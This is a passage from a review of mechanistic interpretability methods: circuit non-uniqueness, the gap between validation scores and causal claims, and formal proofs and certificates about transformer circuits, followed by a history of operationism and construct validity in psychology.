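A test that finds no difference is informative only if it can detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task that required two known methods. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a token from the prompt or give an answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both methods. In six of these, a separate ablation test confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLPs. The researchers ran the same analysis on those six.

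| | Word frequency, five Pythia models | Copying and memorising, six small models |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap within a condition | 38.5% to 79.5% | 78.9% |
| Edge overlap between conditions | 36.6% to 76.3% | 21.1% |
| Gain from added edges on other conditions, as a share of the gain on their own | 81% to 97% | −5.6% |

The analysis clearly detects two methods that use different components. This control doesn't show that the analysis would detect a slight difference between methods that share most of their components, as two methods in a pretrained model might.

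Depending on the model, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage as small as 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. It found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which were statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute these to resample ablation, because the advantage was at most 1.2 points with zero ablation and not significant with mean ablation.

That argument is weak for the larger models. With zero ablation, the added edges hardly improved the models' accuracy on any band, so there was almost nothing to compare. With mean ablation, the own-band advantage in the three largest models was 4.8 to 6.9 points, larger than with resample ablation but too variable to be significant. The results support the view that the bands share most of their computation, but don't rule out a small difference.

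### Telling different mechanisms from different edges

Changing the template can produce circuits that fail on each other's prompts, as Rai and colleagues found when they replaced names with letters in IOI. Edge overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits will fail this way. Rai and colleagues' seven pairs that failed in both directions shared 30% to 48% of their edges. Circuits from different frequency bands had similar overlap, averaging 37% in Pythia-1.4B and 43% in Pythia-410M.

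Testing whether circuits transfer, as Rai and colleagues did, distinguishes these cases better. Failure to transfer in both directions suggests that the mechanisms differ. Successful transfer is weaker evidence that the mechanism is shared, because one circuit can contain two mechanisms, like the circuit they found using a mixture of arithmetic and boxes.

Transfer can't show whether A and B compute the same thing, since both came from the same task and both pass on it. Testing that requires intervening on their intermediate values. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a similar test for word frequency in the full models, replacing the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted value at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. However,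 the swap worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence that each model represents the answer in the same way across bands than that it computes the answer in the same way.

Search results can also vary simply because the sample of prompts is finite. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the importance of an edge e as an average over prompts x and their corrupted versions x′:

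μ_e = E[S(e, x, x′)]

S is the effect of patching that edge on one pair of prompts. A search estimates μ_e from a sample and then applies a cutoff, so a small error can add or remove an edge. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the exact effects varied greatly between prompts, and changing several search settings together produced many different circuits. A larger sample would make the estimates more stable, but it wouldn't help if several circuits meet the specification on the whole distribution. Repeating a search can therefore produce different circuits without showing which of these problems caused the difference.

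### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often report a good test score as if it established a causal explanation. A score measures what happened after an intervention. To conclude that a particular mechanism was responsible, researchers also need assumptions about why it happened. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three:

- The circuit includes every causal route to the behaviour.
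- Patching doesn't activate a parallel route that is normally dormant.
- The output measure captures the behaviour that the claim concerns.

A circuit can score high and still violate any of these. The three-edge IOI circuit may violate the second if ablation makes its attention head select the name in a way it normally doesn't.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers to see whether researchers state such assumptions. None had a section devoted to them, six discussed them partially and four didn't state them. Five papers treated a test score as causal support without separating the two, and three more did so in part. In a second audit of 30 papers, neither of the two coders found a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of those papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

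The audits are useful as examples of a common practice, but they have serious limits and can't show how common it is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers in the first audit deliberately, and only one person coded them. In the second audit, the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had a section on assumptions. They also agreed only modestly on how far papers disclosed their assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

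Lin and Liu are also too hard on Wang and colleagues, who they say never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues introduced their completeness criterion because of that possibility, and reported that their circuit failed the criterion's hardest tests. The logical point doesn't depend on this example or on the counts. Lin and Liu ask authors who make causal claims to state their assumptions, test at least one and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. They acknowledge that this could produce boilerplate, and exempt papers that make no causal claim.

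### What a non-unique circuit can still tell us

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. If an explanation lets us predict or control a network, another equally good explanation doesn't make it less useful. They point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* likewise holds that the circuits it found are meaningful and causally relevant, although none is the only mechanism for its task.

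An existence claim can also be surprising. Before anyone found circuit A, it wasn't obvious that less than 4% of GPT-2's edges could choose the right name with the rest set to zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and the circuit did better every time. Passing circuits are therefore rare among subgraphs of their size, even if there are many of them.

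Comparing many passing circuits can also show which parts are stable. In the Pythia models, 57% to 82% of the edges selected in all five conditions also appeared in all three samples, compared with 1% of those selected in only one condition. The attention heads known to copy were mostly in this stable part. Claims about those heads are much safer than claims about any single circuit's full list of edges.

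How much non-uniqueness matters therefore depends on what a researcher wants to do with the circuit. A and B predict equally well which of two names GPT-2 will prefer on ordinary IOI prompts. But a researcher who wants to disable the ability by cutting a few connections would get almost entirely different lists of candidates from A and B, and would have to cut those connections in the full model to find out whether either list is useful.

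## What a proof about a circuit establishes

Somani proved four properties of a quote-closing circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small, and also reported the failed attempts. Those failures changed what the final theorem is about.

### Four properties

As before, D is the list of prompts, P is the reference program, and d(C, x) is the candidate token that circuit C ranks highest on prompt x. C∖e is C with edge e set to zero.

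| Property | Formal statement | Meaning for quote closing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the program | For every x in D, d(C, x) = P(x) | The circuit always prefers the quote that matches the opening one |
| Edge necessity | For every edge e in C, some x in D has d(C, x) ≠ d(C∖e, x) | Cutting any edge changes the choice on at least one prompt |
| Invariance | For all x and x′ in D with R(x, x′), d(C, x) = d(C, x′) | Irrelevant content doesn't affect the choice |
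| Robustness | For every x in D and every η with ‖η‖_∞ ≤ ε, G(r(x) + η) = G(r(x)) | Small changes to the final residual stream don't affect the choice |

R(x, x′) means that prompts x and x′ differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. In the last row, r(x) is the circuit's residual stream after the last layer, and G converts it into a choice between the candidates. The vector η changes each coordinate of the stream by at most ε.

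If the program gives the same answer to two related prompts, agreement implies invariance, because d(C, x) = P(x) = P(x′) = d(C, x′). Invariance is more informative when there is no reference program.

Edge necessity only requires that removing any single edge changes the choice on at least one prompt. A circuit can meet this requirement and still contain two edges that could be removed together without changing any choice. Somani states that edge necessity doesn't make the circuit the smallest possible one.

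### Proving a claim by looking for a counterexample

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To prove agreement, Somani gives the solver the circuit's equations and asks for a prompt x in D with d(C, x) ≠ P(x). If one exists, the solver can return it as a counterexample. If the conditions are unsatisfiable, no such prompt exists and the claim is true.

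For example, suppose a circuit's logit difference in favour of the single quote is 2a − b, where a and b are two activations. On the domain, a lies between 1 and 2, and b between 0 and 1. To prove that the circuit always prefers the single quote, we ask the solver to satisfy

1 ≤ a ≤ 2, 0 ≤ b ≤ 1 and 2a − b ≤ 0

No allowed values of the activations a and b make the logit difference, 2a − b, negative, because 2a is at least 2 and b is at most 1. This proof covers infinitely many pairs of activations. If b could be as large as 3, a solver searching for a counterexample might return a = 1 and b = 3, which give a logit difference of −1.

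Real transformers have much harder equations. Attention multiplies one unknown quantity by another, softmax uses exponentials, and normalisation uses division and square roots. Somani therefore trained a GPT-2-sized model that uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax made of linear pieces, and neurons whose response consists of two straight lines. Somani then removed all 25 normalisation steps by further training, which raised the loss on general web text by only 0.0087. The final model's loss was 0.0716 higher than that of an ordinary GPT-2 trained in the same way.

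A verifier can also return "unknown". In an earlier small model, Somani replaced normalisation with a piecewise-linear step. On 64 of the 128 inputs for each task, a tiny perturbation could shift this step from one linear piece to another, and the proof covered only one piece at a time. Somani found no perturbation that changed a decision, so "unknown" reflected a limit of the proof method. Without the normalisation step, the same kind of model passed.

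The proof covers a version of the circuit that computes with exact fractions, whereas a computer normally rounds as it runs a model. Somani measured a difference of at most 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ between the candidate logits of the exact and rounded versions. Rounding is therefore very unlikely to change a decision, but this measurement is not part of the proof.

### How large a change is safe

Removing the final normalisation makes robustness easy to calculate, because each logit is then a linear function of the final residual stream r:

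ℓ_t(r) = u_t · r + b_t

The vector u_t and the number b_t are fixed for each token t. Let y be the token the circuit chooses, t a competitor, and m the margin ℓ_y(r) − ℓ_t(r). Adding η to the residual stream changes the margin to

m + (u_y − u_t) · η

Each coordinate of η can be anywhere between −ε and ε. The most damaging choice gives every coordinate the size ε and the opposite sign to the matching coordinate of u_y − u_t. This reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of those coordinates, which is their L1 norm. The choice between y and t is therefore safe exactly when

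m > ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁

Dividing the margin by the norm gives the robustness radius. With more than two candidates, the radius is the smallest value over all competitors.

Suppose the margin is 2 and the norm is 100, so the radius is 2/100 = 0.02. If ε is 0.01, the margin can fall by at most 1, so y still leads by at least 1. If ε is 0.02, the worst change produces a tie, and if ε is 0.03, it puts y behind.

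For Somani's final quote circuit, the radii ranged from 0.0151 to 0.0364, with a median of 0.0226. All 1,280 prompts are therefore safe at the chosen ε of 0.01, but some wouldn't be at 0.02. An ε of 0.01 is around 3% of the standard deviation of the full model's residual stream near the output, which was about 0.3.

The property covers every small change at one place in the circuit. It doesn't cover changes to the prompt or to earlier activations. It also doesn't show that the choice would stay the same if the omitted parts of the model became active again, because those parts could change the final residual stream by much more than 0.01.

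### Circuits that were almost exact

Somani first tried to find sparse circuits in the model, as other researchers do, for the quote closing and bracket type tasks. In the bracket type task, the model has to choose between a closing square bracket and a closing curly one.

Three rounds of tests followed a pilot. Each round used one set of prompts to select a circuit and a fresh set to test it. The fresh prompts then joined the selection set for the next round.

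| Round | Prompts for selection | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The bracket circuit from round A made no mistakes on the 256 prompts used to select it, then failed on nine of 256 new ones. That would be a very good result in most studies, but the intended theorem covers every prompt, so neither that circuit nor the 17-edge quote circuit from round C could support it.

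The bracket circuit in round C was perfect on the fresh prompts, but it had 340 edges and 158 nodes, including all 144 attention heads. A model of this size has 158 nodes in total, counting the heads, MLPs, input and output. The circuit therefore leaves out many connections but doesn't narrow down which components matter.

Both tasks require finding an opening symbol and selecting the closing symbol of the same type. Somani concludes that the circuits differ in size because of how the model distributes the two behaviours, not because of how complicated the algorithms are. These experiments also don't rule out a smaller bracket circuit that the search method missed.

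### Building a circuit that could be proved

Somani then built an exact sparse circuit instead of searching for one. The new domain combined all 1,280 prompts from round C, including the one on which the quote circuit had failed. It included no fresh prompts because the aim was no longer to show that the result would generalise.

The selected quote circuit used two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0 (the numbers give the layer and the head). Somani replaced the part of each head that computes where to attend with a short program that uses token identities and positions. Each head's other weights still determined what it copied from the positions it attended to and how that affected the output.

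Retraining the whole model made its decisions correct but didn't make it rely on the programs, since removing both left those decisions unchanged. Somani traced this to a backup route that was in the model before the programs were added. With the two original heads set to zero, the model still chose the right quote on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98.1%). Retraining only had to correct the other 24 to make the programs unnecessary.

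To avoid this, Somani froze every other parameter and trained only the weights that carry the programs' output. Setting the programs to zero removes all effects of this training, so the rest of the model can't learn new ways to compensate for their absence. The full model and the circuit then both chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts. Without the two program heads, the model still chose correctly on 1,256.

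A final search found that head 9.0 was unnecessary. The circuit that remained has three edges in a single chain:

embedding → MLP 0 → program head 7.11 → output

Cutting any edge makes the circuit choose the same quote on every prompt, which is wrong for 640 of them, so every edge is necessary in the circuit. The full model hardly needs the program head because it has a backup route, but the test for edge necessity sets everything outside the circuit to zero, including that route.

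Somani acknowledges that the original model may not implement the program and that the theorem doesn't prove the original model contains a three-edge circuit. The method also doesn't remove the backup route, so the proof doesn't identify the only way the modified model closes quotes.

### The object of the proof

A proof may concern the original model or something derived from it. This affects what we can conclude about the original.

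| Object | Example | What the proof tells us about the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | A lower bound on its accuracy | The property holds for the model itself |
| Extracted circuit | Some original edges, with the others set to zero | What those parts can do under that ablation |
| Surrogate | A separate network trained to copy the circuit's decisions | Nothing without evidence that the surrogate matches the circuit |
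| Modified model | A model with a program in place of part of an attention head | Nothing directly about the part that was replaced |

Somani proved all four properties for circuits extracted from a much smaller model, with about 8,000 parameters and 32 possible tokens. The quote circuit had three edges, the bracket circuit had six, and each task had 128 possible inputs. These proofs are about the neural circuits themselves, and showing that a circuit makes the same decisions as the full model requires a separate comparison.

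Surrogates are useful when a circuit's equations are too hard for a solver. Somani trained a small network to reproduce the decisions of each of two circuits from Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse models, then used a solver to compare the network with a proposed program. If the network matches both the circuit and the program on every input in the domain, the program also matches the circuit. This argument fails if the network and the circuit differ on any of those inputs, even if the solver proves that the network and the program match.

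### Counterexamples inside and outside the domain

The program proposed as a description of the quote-closing surrogate matched all the examples used to fit it. But the solver found a counterexample inside the intended domain, an exclamation mark followed by a double quote and another exclamation mark. For this input, the circuit and the surrogate returned a single quote, while the program returned a double quote.

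If the task is to match the opening quote, the program was correct where the circuit was not, so it failed only as a description of the circuit. The corresponding program for brackets passed on every input in its bounded domain.

The three-edge circuit has a different counterexample, a synthetic input of at most three tokens. This input isn't among the 1,280 prompts, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that the circuit doesn't implement the program on every input. The theorem's restriction to the listed prompts is therefore at least partly necessary.

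Somani drew the proposed programs from a restricted family, so the counterexample to the surrogate's program doesn't rule out a program from outside that family.

### What proof adds to running every prompt

Running the circuit on every prompt in a list of 1,280 is enough to check agreement. Running it again with each of the three edges removed, one at a time, checks edge necessity, and comparing decisions on related prompts checks invariance. A solver makes these checks systematic, but it isn't needed when the domain is a short list.

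The final verification works one prompt at a time. Once the prompt is known, the program's attention pattern is fixed, and the verifier can determine which straight line describes each neuron's response. The whole circuit then reduces to exact arithmetic. Checking all four properties took 66.61 seconds, with no measurable time spent on solver search. The earlier encoding, which kept all the intermediate variables, took about 494 seconds just to build for one prompt.

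Exact arithmetic removes uncertainty about rounding in the exported circuit, and a saved record lets other people recheck the calculation. The proof mainly adds a robustness result, which covers infinitely many changes to the residual stream that nobody could test one by one. Even this result doesn't require a solver's search, because the inequality for the radius is enough to establish it.

Proof methods are more useful when the domain is too large to list. They can also cover variation in things other than the inputs, such as the ablation or the dataset used to find the circuit.

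### Every input in a region, every ablation in a range

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, gives guarantees about circuits in small image classifiers. One guarantees that the circuit's output stays within a distance δ of the model's output for every input in a continuous region, with activations outside the circuit held fixed. Another covers a fixed list of inputs, but allows the activations outside the circuit to take any set of values the model could produce on inputs from a continuous region.

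To prove the first guarantee, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full model and give both the same input. A verifier checks whether their outputs can differ by more than δ. To prove the second, they give the model a different input from the region, and the circuit uses the model's activations for the components it omits.

They compared this method with a search that tested only sampled inputs, using zero ablation in both. The table shows the proportion of sampled circuits that satisfied the guarantee, along with average circuit sizes and search times. The components are neurons for handwritten digits and, for the other datasets, filters that each detect a pattern across an image.

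| Images | Sampled circuits that passed | Components, sampled | Components, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour images (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

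Every circuit from the proof-based search passed, as the method requires. These circuits were only slightly larger but took thousands of times as long to find. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation met the guarantee about ablations between 33.3% and 63.3% of the time.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit. Suppose a network computes the exclusive or (XOR) of these six nodes, so that its output is x₂:

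v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

Removing a node means leaving it out of the XOR. A circuit is valid if its output is still x₂ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a valid circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks it | All six nodes, because v₁ is essential |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
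| Subset-minimal | Removing any nonempty set of nodes breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No valid circuit has fewer nodes | {v₁} |

The circuit of all six nodes isn't locally minimal because v₆ is idle and can be removed on its own. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} isn't subset-minimal because v₂ and v₃ cancel and can be removed together. Niels and Iván's toy network had the same problem. Nothing can be removed from the circuit {v₂, v₄}, but {v₁} does the same job with one node.

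A standard search removes parts one at a time, so it can miss pairs that could be removed together because their effects cancel. Hadad and colleagues prove that this search finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. Most faithfulness tests lack this property, because adding a head may move the circuit's output away from the model's.

If a circuit is robust to a wide enough range of ablations, meaning that it works whatever values in that range the omitted parts are given, it should also work when some of those parts compute their own values. The proof requires the range to contain every combination of values that could arise in this way. Even then, the circuit may not be the smallest valid one, and finding the smallest can take a great deal of computation.

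### Edits to the dataset

A circuit can pass every faithfulness test on its dataset and still change when someone replaces a few examples and repeats the search. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to guarantee stability against such edits. Their method works with existing circuit searches and consists of these steps:

1. Make 1,000 random subsets of the dataset, deleting each example with probability p.
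2. Search for a circuit on each subset.
3. Keep the components for which there is strong statistical evidence that the search would select them in more than a proportion τ of such subsets.

The method abstains and leaves a component out when there is too little support for either including or excluding it. The results hold with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the 1,000 subsets are a sample.

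To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose someone replaces r examples. A random subset omits all of them with probability pʳ, and the replacements then make no difference. A component's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. It remains a majority if

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2, or equivalently r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

For image models, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives a limit of 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit to a dataset of 50 images. For three tasks in GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts each, they report limits of 8 to 59 edits, depending on the settings.

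The largest limits come from deleting each of the 100 prompts with probability 0.99. The subsets then contain one prompt on average, and about 37% of them are empty, so a guarantee for 59 edits doesn't mean that a search using all 100 prompts would be that stable.

The theorem states that a certified component keeps the same status after any permitted edit, but its proof covers only the majority vote. It doesn't guarantee that rerunning the complete method returns the same circuit. In the image example, one edit could lower the share of searches that include a component from 95% to 55%. That is still a majority, but the method requires more than 95%, so it would abstain and remove the component from the circuit.

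Stability is also different from faithfulness, since a search that ignored the data and always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable. In Anani and colleagues' experiments, certified circuits performed well. For IOI in GPT-2, they needed 12.9% of the edges to reach perfect accuracy, while circuits from the ordinary search needed 30%. But these tests compared the circuits' outputs with the correct answers rather than with the full model's outputs.

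That choice matters most on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected to fool image classifiers. The full model classified 7% of the images correctly and the certified circuits 94%, so their outputs differed on at least 87% of the images. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always output that class would score 100%. The high accuracy may make these circuits useful classifiers, but it is evidence against them as explanations of the full model's decisions.

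### A proof about a small model's accuracy

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of whole models. The models are one-layer transformers trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to.

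Running a model on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use what they had learned about the model's parts. The table gives averages over 151 trained models.

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Use the separate paths through the model | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
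| Also use simplified accounts of those paths | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The middle proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input. It shows that if a model correctly handles certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also correctly handle other sequences. The shortest proof in the table does not require checking every sequence in that first set.

A lower bound of 70.2% means that the shorter proof can guarantee less, not that the model makes more mistakes. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, Gross and colleagues have to assume the value that would hurt the model's performance most, which they describe as a worst-case ablation. Small errors in several parts can then add up to a very weak guarantee, even if they would largely cancel in the actual model.

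More faithful explanations generally gave better bounds. For instance, one type of proof treated the attention scores as a simple function of each number's size, and its bounds were tighter for models in which this was closer to being true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends proving such bounds to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

A weak bound, however, may be due to the proof technique as well as the explanation. One technique for bounding sums more tightly raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with a similar amount of computation. Because the bound concerns accuracy, even a strong one doesn't show that the explanation is the only correct account of the model.

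### Guarantees at larger scale

These guarantees cover different things, so a larger certified number in one study doesn't make its result stronger than another's.

| Study | What varies within the guarantee | What the guarantee concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Somani | Listed prompts and changes to the final residual stream | The decisions of a modified circuit |
| Hadad and colleagues | Continuous inputs or ablations | Agreement between a circuit and its model |
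| Anani and colleagues | Edits to the dataset | The majority vote on each component |
| Gross and colleagues | All possible inputs to a small model | The model's average accuracy |

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that the methods in the second and fourth rows still work only on small models and that neither provides a uniquely correct circuit. Anani and colleagues could use GPT-2 and larger image models because their method only needs to rerun a search, without proving anything about the model's internal equations.

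Statistical guarantees also avoid those equations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals for how well an explanation predicts the results of interventions. The intervals remain valid even if a researcher checks them repeatedly and stops sampling once they are precise enough. Asiaee applied them to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and found that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. Each estimate is for a chosen distribution of interventions, so it can change with that distribution and doesn't rule out rare failures.

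### A valid proof of an uninformative claim

If the equations are right and the proof is sound, the claim it proves is certain. However, that claim may not answer the question that led someone to study the circuit.

In Somani's pilot experiment, the quote and bracket circuits appeared to be exact on all 128 rows of the dataset. But the dataset contained only 16 different templates, each repeated eight times. Somani noticed the mistake and didn't use the results as evidence of generalisation. A solver could have proved agreement on every row without revealing the repetition, because repeating a prompt doesn't make that claim false.

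## How psychology argued over what its tests measure

For about a century, psychologists have argued over how to tell whether a test of anxiety measures anxiety. A questionnaire can give the same person the same score every week and still measure something else. Anxiety is a construct, which nobody observes directly, so researchers have to choose an operationalization (a concrete procedure that produces a score) and then justify calling that score "anxiety".

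### Concepts as sets of operations

One early answer, operationism, came from physics and held that a concept means nothing beyond the procedure for measuring it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Percy Bridgman had produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ways to measure them as he went. Einstein had also shown that "simultaneous" has no fixed meaning for distant events until someone specifies how to judge it.

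In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. We measure a house by laying a rod along it repeatedly. A surveyor measures a large piece of land by taping one base line and calculating the rest from angles between beams of light, which assumes that light travels in straight lines. No one can check the distance to a star with a rod. Bridgman thought that, strictly, each method defines a different concept, which should have its own name. He accepted a single name for convenience as long as the methods agree wherever both work, but warned that more accurate experiments might one day show that they disagree.

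Psychology already had a similar-sounding slogan, "intelligence is what the tests test". During the First World War, US Army psychologists tested huge numbers of soldiers and reported an average "mental age" of about fourteen, which alarmed the public. The journalist Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that numerical results make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote the slogan a few months later, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*.

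Boring called this a narrow definition and a point of departure, to keep only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people often quote it as if it ended the discussion. He began extending the definition in the same article. Since people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, he proposed that the tests share a common factor, which he compared to the power of an engine. He also pointed out that some competent army surgeons had scored low, so the tests evidently missed much of what makes a mind useful.

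Boring's student Stanley Smith Stevens turned operationism into a programme for psychology in two papers in 1935. Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* explains that Stevens wanted psychologists to define all their concepts by public and repeatable operations, and held that every operation comes down to telling things apart. A psychologist could then study loudness by recording which tones a listener can distinguish, without access to anyone's private sensations. Stevens promised a revolution that would end the possibility of revolutions, and Verhaegh found from Boring's comments on the drafts that the phrase was Boring's.

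Within a few years most American psychologists were operationists of some kind. Bridgman disliked this, and said in 1953 that he had created a Frankenstein.

### The trouble with one concept per procedure

If a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape around their chest both read 37, the match means nothing, because the instruments measure different things. The philosopher L. J. Russell objected in 1928 that, on Bridgman's view, agreement between two ways of measuring length should mean just as little. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, a history of operationism in psychology, adds that two rulers would also define two concepts, as would two people using the same ruler, or one person using it on different days.

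Carl Hempel, another philosopher, thought the resulting concepts would be too numerous to manage and would defeat one aim of science, which is to explain many observations with a few connected ideas. A second difficulty is that a procedure can't mismeasure a concept it defines. If "intelligence" means the score on a particular test, that test is automatically valid. By the same reasoning, a test that measures shoe size would be a valid intelligence test if its author defined intelligence as the result.

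In partial reply, Bridgman didn't deny that two procedures might measure the same thing, but he wanted physicists to show it instead of assuming it. That is sensible advice, but it relies on the idea that two procedures can measure the same thing. Green notes that Bridgman also called some operations better than others. A digital watch can be a better timekeeper than a spring-driven one only if time is something other than the reading on either watch. Bridgman later conceded that equating meaning with operations went too far when taken out of context.

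The philosopher Uljana Feest defends a milder reading, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which psychologists used operational definitions as partial and temporary statements of what they would count as a sign of the thing they were studying. Edward Tolman, for instance, defined a rat's hunger as the time since its last feeding. He needed a way to make some rats hungrier than others and to let other laboratories do the same, and the definition gave him one without requiring him to believe that hunger was nothing else.

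This reading fits Boring's article well and avoids the multitude of concepts. But if an operational definition is provisional, psychologists need a reason to keep or replace it, and the operation itself can't supply one.

### Meaning from a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, looked for that reason in theory. They had worked on an American Psychological Association committee that was drawing up standards for tests. Psychologists usually checked a test against a criterion, such as later job performance, or checked that its questions were a fair sample of some subject, such as spelling. Neither method works for anxiety, because psychologists have no single behaviour they accept as the criterion and no agreed list of what anxiety covers.

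They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it appears. These laws may connect constructs to one another, constructs to observations, or observations to one another. Together the laws form a nomological network (from the Greek *nomos*, law), and at least some must lead to testable predictions.

They illustrate this with an invented test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) Anyone who uses X only to predict sweating doesn't need to interpret it further. If someone says that X measures proneness to anxiety, the rival explanation that X measures academic ambition becomes relevant. More evidence can help decide between the two explanations.

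| Measure compared with test X | Correlation | Bearing on the two explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sweating after news of a failed exam | 0.50 | Fits both |
| Ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers | 0.45 | Favours anxiety |
| Loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shock | 0.55 | Favours anxiety |
| An existing anxiety scale | 0.68 | Favours anxiety |
| Social class, career aims and values | Negligible | Counts against ambition |

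No single row settles whether the test measures anxiety. The case that it does depends on a theory that predicts the first four correlations and doesn't predict the ones that weren't found.

A test can become more trustworthy than the standard first used to check it. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Then they found that thermometers gave more regular results than touch did, and physicists developed a theory that explained why mercury expands. We now trust the thermometer when it disagrees with touch. Cronbach and Meehl thought that intelligence tests had followed a similar path. Alfred Binet's early test was accepted because it agreed with teachers' judgements, but by 1955 a psychologist whose test gave a child an IQ of 135 would have kept that result even if three teachers called the child stupid.

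Cronbach and Meehl doubted that one number could usually express construct validity, but thought that correlations could sometimes set limits on it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, then creativity would account for between 36% and 84% of the variation. The lower limit is tentative because the test and the puzzle might share something other than creativity.

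### What a failed prediction refutes

A prediction about test scores never depends on the test alone. Let T be the claim that the test measures the construct, N the relevant part of the network, and E the claim that the experiment was a fair trial. If the prediction P follows from all three together, then

(T and N and E) implies P

so a false P shows only that at least one of T, N and E is false. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychoanalytic theory that predicted certain responses to inkblots would be more common among paranoid patients. If they aren't, the inkblot test may be at fault, or the theory of paranoia may be. The result shows that the connection between them is unreliable, but not which end to repair.

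Researchers have to decide whether to change the test or the theory by looking at the other evidence for each. They suspect the test if many different experiments support the theory, and the theory if the test has a long record of success. They need new data to check either change, because they chose it to fit the old data. Cronbach and Meehl also said that a test's developer may gamble on changing the theory, but users shouldn't base decisions on the test until new evidence supports the change.

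This freedom to choose what to repair could protect a bad test indefinitely. Cronbach and Meehl answered that the network must be public and explicit, so that other people can see what the developer changed. They also saw that validation depends on people accepting roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does.

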